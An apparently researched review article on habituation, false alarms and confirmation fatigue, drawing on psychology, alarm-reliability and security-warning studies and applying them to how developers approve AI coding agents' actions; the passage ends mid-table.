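# Warning habituation and confirmation fatigue: when people stop reading what they approve

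## Warnings, confirmations and habituation

A warning is a message about a possible harm, whether or not it requires a response. Examples include a browser page about an untrustworthy website and an alarm in an aircraft cockpit. A confirmation request, such as the prompt that appears before 300 files are deleted, halts an action until somebody approves or refuses it. People who see the same message many times tend to read it less, and some end up pressing the button by reflex. Psychologists call this weakening of response habituation. Confirmation fatigue is a looser term for answering confirmation requests less carefully as they accumulate, whatever the cause.

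The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, using software or acting on websites. An agent's confirmation request is called an approval request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how the company's coding agent originally stopped for approval at every file change and command by default. Anthropic has since changed that default on several plans.

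Suppose a developer sets such an agent to repair some failing tests. In the first hour it sends forty requests for approval to do things like list a folder, run the tests, install a library or edit a file. All are harmless, and she approves them all, faster as the hour goes on. The forty-first request appears in the same box with the same two buttons, but its command would delete the only copy of her customers' records, and she approves it too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the general pattern as approval fatigue.

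A real data loss in February 2026 looks similar at first. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes letting Claude Code manage the cloud servers of his online course platform through Terraform, a tool that builds and removes infrastructure from written descriptions. While clearing away duplicate resources it had created, the agent said it would run a command called terraform destroy. Grigorev thought that this "looked logical" and did not stop it. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an older file, which led Terraform to include the live platform in what it would remove. The command wiped out a database with two and a half years of coursework, and Amazon's support staff needed about a day to restore it. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he adds that he was running the agent with its permission checks off, so he was not approving a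 stream of requests. He considered the proposal and let it through because he reasoned from a false premise. A more noticeable dialog might have saved the invented developer's records but would probably have done little for Grigorev.

### Why a repeated message loses its pull

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. The definition by Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008) in *Habituation Revisited*, quoted in the pain research review *Habituation to pain*, excludes any decline caused by sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue or muscle fatigue. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* points out that the word refers both to the decline an observer sees and to the hidden process that presumably produces it. Recording the decline is not enough to show that this process occurred.

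The psychologist Evgeny Sokolov explained habituation as a comparison. As Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) summarize his account in *Context-Specific Habituation*, the nervous system keeps a model of past stimulation and checks each new input against it. A mismatch triggers the orienting response, the turning of attention towards something new. The better the match, the more the nervous system inhibits that response. A dialog box therefore draws the eyes the first time it appears, because the nervous system has no model of it, but by the twentieth time it may match the model before the user has read a word. This is a problem for approval requests, because nearly everything in them stays the same from one to the next, and the part that matters may be a single file name.

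Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed two processes in place of Sokolov's single comparison with a stored model. They based their dual-process theory on recordings from the spinal cords of cats, where some neurons responded less with each repetition and others responded more before they too declined. The theory assigns habituation to the direct pathway between stimulus and response, and sensitization, a temporary increase, to a separate system that sets the general level of arousal. Observed behaviour combines the two, so a strong stimulus can provoke a growing response at first, and sometimes a lasting one, as Prescott (1998) notes in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*. This gives a reason why a loud alarm might hold attention for longer than a grey box. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, apply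 both ideas to computer warnings, but they wrongly attribute Sokolov's stored-model comparison to dual-process theory.

*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of Allan Wagner's later model in which many small elements in memory represent a stimulus. Each element is inactive, active or refractory, and a refractory element must return to the inactive state before it can become active again. Only active elements drive the response. In the paper's standard example, a brief stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At every later moment (the model's unit of time), 10% of the active elements turn refractory and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive. After 32 moments, about 49% of all elements are refractory, 3% are still active and 48% are inactive. A second showing newly activates 80% of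 the inactive elements, or about 38% of the total, so the response is about half the size of the first. After a long enough pause, the elements return to the inactive state and the response comes back.

Wagner added another mechanism for declines that last for days. A person comes to associate a repeated stimulus with its surroundings, and returning to those surroundings puts some of the stimulus's elements into the refractory state before it occurs. Dissegna and colleagues give the example of a man who no longer hears his bedside clock in the bedroom but hears it all night when he takes it to the sofa. By the same logic, a developer who overlooks a dialog in her usual window might notice it in an unfamiliar one.

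Hall and Rodriguez, whose account Dissegna and colleagues also describe, argue instead that a stimulus loses its salience because nothing follows it. If they are right, an occasional request that turns out to matter should slow the decline even when the confirmation box always looks the same. If the response weakens because the stimulus is expected, the request's appearance and setting should have more influence.

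### The features that bear on warnings

Researchers agree much more about how habituation behaves than about why it behaves that way. Rankin and colleagues list ten features of habituation, and Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues quote each of them.

The first item on the list is that the response declines with repetition, often steeply at the start, until it levels off. More frequent repetition makes the decline faster or deeper, so forty requests in an hour should reduce attention sooner than forty in a month. Further repetitions may still have an effect even after the response levels off, for example by delaying its recovery.

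Recovery is the partial return of the response after a period without the stimulus. A night or a weekend away from the dialog should bring some attention back. But after several rounds of decline and recovery, the response tends to fall faster or further, so a weekend away may not undo the effect of a month of approvals.

Habituation generalizes when it carries over from one message to a similar one. To measure this, an experimenter waits until a stimulus has lost its effect, presents a new one and compares the two responses. Generalization is probably the most troublesome feature of habituation for software, because a hundred harmless requests can dull a user's response to a dangerous one they have never seen before, if both appear in the same kind of dialog box.

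Habituation to one message generalizes only to similar ones, so a sufficiently different message draws a response again. Showing something new between repetitions can also revive the response to the old, unchanged message, an effect psychologists call dishabituation. The effect shrinks when the same new stimulus is repeated. *The mechanism of dishabituation* (Steiner and Barry, 2014) describes two explanations. In Sokolov's, the new stimulus disrupts the habituation itself, while in Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory it adds a burst of arousal on top of the habituation. A burst of arousal would presumably strengthen the response to everything on the screen for a while, including unimportant messages.

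### Habit, tiredness, reasoned disregard and complacency

A quick click on "approve" is consistent with habituation, but also with several other causes that require different remedies.

A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off automatically. In an appendix to their paper, Vance and colleagues place habituation at the start of the path from message to action, where it weakens attention, and habit at the end, where it governs behaviour. They also class habit as associative learning and habituation as nonassociative, though Wagner's work on surroundings blurs that distinction. Either can occur alone. A commuter who no longer notices the station announcements has habituated without taking any action, and a user may look straight at a dialog with her finger already on the Enter key. An eye tracker can show whether her gaze still lands on the text. To test for habit, an experimenter can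 swap the dialog's two buttons while leaving its appearance largely unchanged, and a habitual clicker will tend to click where "approve" used to be.

Fatigue is hard to distinguish from habituation because rest relieves both, so overnight improvement doesn't show which one a reviewer had. Changing the message in the middle of a session is a better test. Steiner and Barry treat recovery after such a change as the mark of habituation, because a new stimulus interrupts habituation but not fatigue. A tired reviewer should also do poorly on kinds of request she has never seen, and late in a long shift even if it contained hardly any requests.

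Some people read a warning, judge that the danger is remote or that stopping would be more trouble than it is worth, and go ahead. They are still paying attention, so they can describe the message afterwards, and their choice changes when its content or the stakes change. Grigorev's case is an example, and it shows that even a considered approval can be disastrous when the person lacks the decisive fact.

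Complacency towards automation means that people check a machine too little because they trust it. Since they trust the agent itself, redesigning the dialog should make little difference, while a visible mistake by the agent should make them start checking again. Complacency can also occur without any messages, as when a developer accepts an agent's code without reading it. To isolate it, an experimenter would keep the number and appearance of the requests constant and vary what the reviewers believe about the agent's track record.

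In ordinary work, these causes occur together. A developer approving an agent's action at six in the evening may be tired, trust the agent because it has worked well so far, and be habituated to a dialog she has seen two hundred times. Her click alone is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

### What the rates measure

Two common measures describe what people do after a warning. The adherence rate is the share of warnings after which the user takes the safer course. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that the user dismisses to proceed. If the user can only proceed or turn back, the two rates add up to 100%. Neither depends on whether the danger was real, so someone who turns back from a safe website because of a false alarm counts towards adherence.

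The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses to approve. Calculating it requires knowing which actions were dangerous, and in everyday use hardly anybody knows. Researchers can instead run a seeded test, in which they place a known danger among ordinary items and see whether the reviewer notices it.

For AI agents the number that companies can most easily collect is the approval rate, the share of requests that users approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts it at 97% for that agent's permission prompts, and concedes that most of them are probably for safe, routine commands. Take 100 requests of which 97 are safe and 3 are dangerous:

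| Reviewer | Safe requests approved | Dangerous requests approved | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 97 of 97 | 0 of 3 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses three safe requests, misses every danger | 94 of 97 | 3 of 3 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 97 of 97 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0% |

A perfect reviewer and a useless one can have the same approval rate. If *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses, the approval rate is (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*). The approval rate alone is therefore not enough to determine *d*, *c* and *f*.

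Once *d*, the share of requests that are dangerous, is known, the approval rate does limit the possible catch rate, because a reviewer cannot catch more dangerous requests than she refuses. If 10 requests in 100 were dangerous, an approval rate of 97% would mean a catch rate of at most 30%. If only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a rate of 97% would mean that people were refusing at least 29 safe requests in every 1,000. They might have good reasons, since developers also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because users may be reading less or the agent may be proposing better commands.

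### Kinds of evidence

Vance and colleagues tabulated eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings. Seven inferred habituation from behaviour, for instance because people who ignored a warning also recognized it. Two measured brain activity or eye movements, and two tested whether users noticed changed text in a familiar dialog. All eleven studied people at a single point in time, so none could measure recovery from one day to the next.

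Brain imaging and eye tracking can show whether people pay less attention to a message as it recurs, but they can't by themselves establish that people then do something unsafe. Controlled experiments can test whether a warning's design or timing changes what people do, though participants often see far more warnings in an hour than anyone would in ordinary life. Telemetry, the usage data that browsers and other programs send back to their makers, records how often people proceed past warnings on their own machines, with their own data at stake. It seldom shows whether they read the message or whether the danger was real.

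Alarm records from control rooms and hospitals show how many messages a person receives and, where somebody has checked them, how many called for action. Surveys and interviews are good for studying reasons, trust and annoyance, and therefore reasoned disregard and complacency. They are less suited to studying habituation, because users may not be aware that it has happened to them. Seeded tests are the closest measure of whether approvals serve their purpose, because they measure the catch rate directly, but reviewers who know that tests are coming may read more carefully.

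## Why false alarms and rare dangers lower attention

People can have good reason to ignore a warning even when they are alert and have read it, which is the reasoned disregard described above. A false alarm is a warning or request that appears when there is no danger. If nearly all of a system's warnings are false alarms, someone who dismisses every one will seldom be wrong.

### How many warnings are real

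The predictive value of a warning system is the share of its warnings that point to a real danger. It depends on the share of actions that are dangerous (*d*), the share of dangerous actions that set off a warning (the detection rate, *h*) and the share of safe actions that also set one off (the false-alarm rate, *a*). Real warnings then follow *dh* of all actions and false ones follow (1 − *d*)*a*, so:

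predictive value = *dh* / (*dh* + (1 − *d*)*a*)

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a system detects 95% of dangerous actions and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those set off a warning. The other 99,900 are safe, but 4,995 of them also set off a warning. Because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, even a 5% false alarm rate means the user sees about 53 false alarms for each real one.

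Better detection would barely raise the predictive value, which would still be just under 2% if the system caught all 100 dangers. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to about 16%. For half the warnings to be real, the system could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 1,050 safe actions. An agent that asks for approval before every action has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the predictive value of its requests equals the share of actions that are dangerous, here 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to hospital bedside alarms, which a later section covers.

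Whether a warning is worth checking also depends on the stakes. If *p* is the predictive value, *L* the average loss that a check would prevent and *C* the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*, checking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*. In the example, *L* has to be more than about 54 times *C*, so a one-minute check is worthwhile only if the average danger would waste more than about 54 minutes, assuming the check always reveals the danger.

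### Experiments on false alarms

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* with people expecting an electric shock. In one experiment, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz had already found that most participants who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. He used this pattern to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. The distinction matters for software too, because a user can stop being alarmed by a dialog and still read it.

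In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

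The calculation above doesn't predict matching, because if every alarm looks the same and carries the same stakes, the best policy is to answer all of them or none. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Somebody who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while somebody who matches by answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even with money at stake and no pattern to exploit, though many matchers rate the all-or-none strategy as better once they hear it described. The paper treats matching as an intuitive response that people often don't stop to override.

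So people seem to track how reliable an alarm is, but they don't work out the best response to it. If people still matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability at a predictive value of 2%, which is far below anything Bliss and colleagues tested, a user who couldn't tell real warnings from false ones would respond to about two of the 95 real ones.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared false alarms with missed dangers in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that made no mistakes. A third group had a false-alarm-prone aid, which announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were real. A fourth had a miss-prone aid, which announced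 only 8 of the 40 failures but never raised a false alarm. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Students took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm with the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to spot the corresponding failures. The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of real alarms, far more than probability matching would predict, and accepted 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students checked the gauge before they answered, and students who can check have less need to guess whether an alarm is real.

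Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is leaving the gauge alone while the aid is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because an aid that signals every failure can be trusted when it is silent. But the false-alarm group also did worse at the joystick task during the silent periods, with an average tracking error of 243, against 98 and 131 in the groups with no aid and a perfect aid. The miss-prone group's error was 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group's.

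Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. The students were still paying attention, though, with more of it on the gauge and less on the joystick. A developer doing the equivalent would distrust an agent's warnings and inspect every command herself, which is safe but slow.

A study of working air traffic controllers did not find the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts wear down people's response to true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts about aircraft getting too close to each other, and 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true alerts, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

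The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. The controllers also had an independent view of the danger on their radar screens, and about half of their alerts were true, so the result can't be applied to a user who sees one real warning in 54 and has only the dialog to go on. The study does show that a high false-alarm rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Ignored alerts don't prove it either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief.

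### Why people miss rare dangers

Rarity can make people miss things even without false alarms. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

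Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers during clinical practice but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may account for some of that gap.

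Part of this effect could be reasonable. Someone who expects one request in 1,000 to be dangerous should demand stronger evidence before refusing one than someone who expects one in two. Rewards also matter, as the cost account predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence.

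Newer evidence again suggests that people miss rare targets because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets.

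Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity also has some direct effect. They also measured mind wandering by self-report, and a participant who suspects she has just missed a target may be more willing to say her mind was elsewhere. If they are right, though, a reviewer of mostly harmless requests may miss dangers because she isn't thinking about the requests at all, which neither habituation to the dialog nor a calculation of costs explains.

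### Threat image projection

If people miss dangers because they are rare, one remedy is to make dangers seem more common. Threat image projection, which many airports use, inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then learn from a message whether they found the projected threat, missed it, or flagged something that the system did not project (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

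Threat image projection is a seeded test, since the system records where every projected threat is and can calculate each screener's catch rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take remedial training. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to research on the efficiency of people who watched radar screens or inspected goods. A later section describes a seeded test of people who use coding agents.

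Becker and colleagues tested whether seeding can improve a screener's catch rate as well as measure it. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Half of the students saw 50 seeded displays scattered among 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. An airport or a software company would probably have to seed far less often.

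The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the seeded displays contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. In a third experiment, which tracked the eyes of 32 students, seeding raised the share of targets they found from 68% to 76%, but they did not inspect more items per display. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays. By analogy, seeding an approval queue with requests to delete files might make a developer better at noticing deletions without helping her notice a command that sends passwords to a stranger.

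These results don't support the idea that seeding keeps people generally alert. Becker and colleagues think their laboratory work makes a direct benefit at airports more plausible, but they still treat it as only a possibility. It is hard to confirm on the job because real threats are so rare and a missed one may leave no record. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that using seeded cases worked no better than having two people screen each image.

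Other remedies have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was giving people short periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also led to more false alarms.

### When ignoring advice is reasonable

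Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who choose weak passwords and click past warnings are behaving rationally, though experts often call them lazy. He argues that security advice in general protects users from the direct harm of attacks, but that the effort of following it is a far greater burden.

Suppose a piece of advice takes a minute a day to follow, or about six hours a year, and would prevent a ten-hour loss that happens to one user in 100 each year. The average user would spend six hours to save six minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show why Herley doesn't think better education will solve the problem if following the advice takes more time than it saves.

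Herley weighs the burden of following advice against its benefit. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) add that different demands draw on the same limited willingness to comply. They interviewed 17 employees of two large organizations about their reasons for following or not following security policies, and found that the decision depended on the burdens and benefits to the employee personally. Compliance declines after a certain point, so an organization should save its demands for where they matter most.

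If that is right, a pointless approval request takes up the user's time and makes them less willing to deal with the next one. A tiresome password policy could also reduce that willingness, even though it looks nothing like the agent's dialog. The interviews support the idea that effort and interference with work matter, as does *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of 126 employees' reasons for not complying. They don't show how large the budget is or whether it refills overnight.

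### Where the cost argument fails

The argument is weakest when losses are rare and very large. Suppose that 94 of the 95 real dangers among the 5,090 warnings would each take ten minutes to repair, but the last would destroy a database, a loss of 1,000 hours. Checking every warning for a minute would take about 85 hours and be well worth the time. But a user who sees 500 of these warnings has about a 91% chance of never seeing the one that matters. She would probably encounter about nine minor dangers, which would take an hour and a half to repair, while checking all 500 warnings would have taken over eight hours. From her own experience, she would conclude that ignoring warnings is sensible.

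A better estimate of the average loss would correct this mistake, but an average doesn't show how large a single loss can be. A company can absorb a thousand one-hour losses and still be ruined by a single loss of a thousand hours, because it may not survive long enough for the time saved on other days to make up for it.

When losses fall on other people, the user's reasoning can be correct and still lead to harm. The developer in the opening example spends her own time reading approval requests, but her customers would suffer much of the harm if their records were lost. Herley asks whether following advice is worth the effort for the user, and Beautement and colleagues describe costs and benefits as the employee sees them, so neither calculation has to include harm to the customers.

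Even when all the consequences fall on the user, she can't find out whether a particular request is serious without reading it, and reading is the effort she is trying to avoid. Weighing that effort against the likely harm can justify a general policy of not reading, but she can't use it to work out which requests are safe to skip. Something other than the user has to separate the serious requests from the rest before they reach her.

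### Telling reasoned disregard from habituation

Reasoned disregard and habituation predict different responses to certain changes:

| Change | Reasoned disregard predicts | Habituation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More of the warnings are real, with the same number and appearance | Users respond more once they learn of it | Little change, if repetition alone causes the decline |
| The warning looks different but is no more reliable | Little lasting change | Attention returns for a while |
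| The user has a weekend without warnings | No change | Attention partly recovers |
| The user knows from the start that nearly all warnings are false | She may ignore even the first one | The first one still draws attention |
| The stakes rise and the user knows it | She checks more often | Little change while the warning looks the same |

The predictions in the first row partly overlap. On Hall and Rodriguez's account, more real warnings should also slow habituation. And a user who stopped reading for good reasons may never discover that the warnings have improved, so reasoned disregard could persist when it is no longer justified.

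The slow responses in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group could reflect distrust, repetition or both. Their results can't separate these causes either, because the groups differed in how many alarms they heard as well as in how many were real. Over the 80 trials, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times, the perfect one 40 times and the miss-prone one 8 times. A cleaner experiment would give every group the same number of identical alarms and vary only the share that were real, then change the alarm's appearance partway through to see whether attention came back.

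## Eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies of repeated warnings

Vance and colleagues count seven studies that inferred habituation from behaviour without measuring it, including three well-known laboratory studies. Egelman and colleagues (2008) found that people who disregarded a warning tended to recognize it. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants applied their answers from earlier warnings to new ones, even when the risk or context had changed. In a study by Krol and colleagues (2012), 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Habituation would explain these results, but so would a reasoned decision to ignore the warnings.

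### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels across the brain, which change with neural activity. When people see a picture again, many brain regions respond less than they did the first time. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression, and Vance and colleagues note in an appendix that it occurs when the showings are anywhere from milliseconds to days apart.

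Researchers disagree about what causes repetition suppression, much as psychologists disagree about habituation. Some attribute it to neurons that have not yet recovered from responding to the picture. Others think the brain responds less to what it expects. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, cite evidence that the suppression varies with how often people expect pictures to repeat. This favours the second explanation, though both mechanisms may contribute.

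An eye tracker records fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before and inspect less of it, which researchers call the eye-movement memory effect. This happens even when people don't consciously recognize the picture, so an eye tracker can detect something that a survey would miss. The usual explanation is that the memory of the picture becomes easier to retrieve, so the viewer needs fewer looks to take it in. Fewer fixations on a warning may therefore mean either that the viewer is neglecting it or that they already know what it says.

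Mouse tracking is cheaper and works on people's own computers. Researchers treat a fast movement across a warning as a sign of reduced attention. This is the least direct of the three measures, because people also speed up as they learn where the button is.

### The drop at the second showing

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used fMRI to track habituation to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual-processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning was shown and fell further with later showings. A companion eye-tracking study, *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016), found that habituation set in after a few showings and then progressed rapidly. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports an fMRI experiment with 25 people and a mouse-tracking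 experiment with 80. All three papers also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance with each showing.

The general features of habituation predict a steep early decline. Brains respond less to almost any picture the second time, and a viewer may still fully understand the message despite a large drop in visual activity, so the decline doesn't mean that people stop reading a warning after seeing it once.

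### Five days in a scanner

In the first experiment of their 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues measured attention over five days instead of in a single session. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 at an American university and lost one to a scanner malfunction. The other 15 lay in the scanner at the same time each day for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images in random order, for three seconds each:

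- 20 static warnings, four times each without any change
- 20 polymorphic warnings, once in each of four versions
- 20 screens from ordinary software, four times each
- 20 software screens that they had not seen before, once each

The images included 160 warnings, although Vance and colleagues later refer to 260 warnings a day. Participants rated how severe the content was and answered 99.8% of the time. The unfamiliar screens served as a control for tiredness, which should dull the response to new images too. But they were all ordinary software screens, so researchers could not use them to tell whether people were getting tired of warnings in particular.

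Participants looked at the warnings less as the week went on:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fixations per showing | 9.1 | 8.08 | 8.09 | 7.71 | 7.35 |
| Average time spent in fixations (seconds) | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.08 |

Fixations fell by 19% and looking time by 11%, and more than half of each decline came between the first and second days. On the fifth day, people still looked at each warning for about two of the three seconds it was shown. But they had nothing else to look at and couldn't dismiss it, so someone trying to get back to work might look away much sooner.

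Within a day, each additional showing reduced fixations by about 0.25, for a total drop of roughly 0.76 between the first and the fourth. By the next day, fixations had risen by 0.37, about half of that drop. Over four nights, the unrecovered losses would add up to about 1.6 fixations, close to the 1.75 in the table.

This recovery is less certain than it looks, because individual warnings varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 3.17 fixations. The statistical test also treated nearly 2,400 overnight comparisons as independent, although they came from only 15 people. The brain scans do support the recovery, since activity recovered overnight in four regions, including the visual pathways on both sides of the brain, though there was no significant recovery on the fifth day.

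The scans also suggest that the declines within a day and across the week may be different processes. Within a day, activity fell in six regions, including the visual pathways. Across days, the main declines were in the left and right insula, which other research links to arousal and the anticipation of something bad. Participants may have first become quicker at taking in the warnings and then become less bothered by them, but this is only a guess, because the insula is active in many mental states.

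### Where the predictions failed

Attention to polymorphic warnings declined more slowly than attention to static ones, both within a day and across the week. In the model that Vance and colleagues fitted to the week's eye movements, fixations fell by 0.115 with each showing of a static warning and by 0.091 with each showing of a polymorphic one, so the decline was about a fifth slower for polymorphic warnings.

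Polymorphic warnings lost fixations more slowly, but the same model estimates that they started with about 0.7 fewer than static ones. At these rates they would need about 30 showings to catch up, and each appeared only 20 times. The lower starting level is partly a product of the design, because some polymorphic warnings were animated, which kept participants from fixating on them while they moved. Their advantage in rate of decline was also weaker when Vance and colleagues analysed looking time instead of the number of fixations. Neither the within-day nor the across-week result for looking time reaches the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance.

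Vance and colleagues also predicted that responses to polymorphic warnings would recover more overnight. They reasoned that a warning that keeps changing leaves a weaker memory, which should fade faster. Neither the eye tracking nor the scans supported this. The researchers further predicted that recovery would shrink from one day to the next, and that it would shrink less for polymorphic warnings. The prediction about polymorphic warnings failed on both measures. The prediction that recovery would shrink failed in the scans, but Vance and colleagues report that the eye tracking supported it. However, the statistic they report for the number of fixations corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, not below 0.05 as they state. The results for looking time support the prediction more clearly.

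These failures are weak evidence against the proposed explanation of why polymorphic warnings work. The researchers had calculated from a pilot study that four participants would be enough to detect the effect of repetition, which is large. A difference in overnight recovery between two kinds of warning would probably be much smaller and could easily go undetected with 15 participants.

### Warnings compared with ordinary screens

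Kirwan and colleagues scanned 22 people in a single session to test whether repetition weakens the brain's response to warnings less than its response to other images. Participants saw 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each, along with 20 screens that appeared only once, and judged whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience. The analysis used a stricter statistical threshold than the five-day experiment, which reduces false positives. An fMRI analysis tests thousands of small cubes of brain tissue at once, and some will seem to respond by chance.

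Brain activity kept falling through all six showings in most of the regions where repetition had an effect, with no sign of levelling off. Warnings drew a stronger response than software screens in three regions, including the right anterior insula, but the response to both weakened at about the same rate. A warning's threatening content therefore seems to have strengthened the reaction without making it last.

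This helps separate the effect of repetition from the effect of false alarms, a problem raised in the previous section. A screenshot of a spreadsheet doesn't warn of danger, so nobody can learn that it is a false alarm, yet the brain's response to it declined much as the response to warnings did. Repetition alone can evidently weaken the neural response, but this doesn't show how much of the neglect of real warnings is due to repetition.

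Activity rose with repetition in two regions of the default mode network, a set of brain areas that become more active when people engage less with a task. Kirwan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing mind wandering. They did not ask participants what they were thinking about, but the self-reports in Dewis and colleagues' study of rare targets support this interpretation. Participants in the scanner pressed the buttons on more than 94% of showings throughout, so steady responses don't prove that someone is paying attention.

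### Carry-over from ordinary notifications

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation generalizes from harmless notifications to security warnings. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants sorted pictures of Batman as animated or photographic. They had ten seconds for each picture and lost a little of their bonus for every mistake. The pictures appeared to come from real external websites. After each one, a box showed the participant's score and stayed on screen until they clicked "continue".

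Each participant saw a single security message. Half saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes, and half after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes. The message imitated one of four Firefox dialogs. A request to share the user's location looked most like the score box, followed by a request to install a browser add-on. Prompts to save a program file and to open a spreadsheet containing macros (small embedded programs) looked less like it. A fifth option, a picture of a yellow duck, was a control for tiredness. The five options and two timings made ten groups of about 60 people each.

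The odds ratio in the table is the odds of clicking through after 14 score boxes divided by the odds without them, so a value of 1 means no carry-over. The other figures follow from the estimates Vance and colleagues published.

| Message | Click-through with no score boxes first | Click-through after 14 | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Change in response time | Change in cursor speed (pixels per millisecond) |
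|---|---|---|---|---|---|
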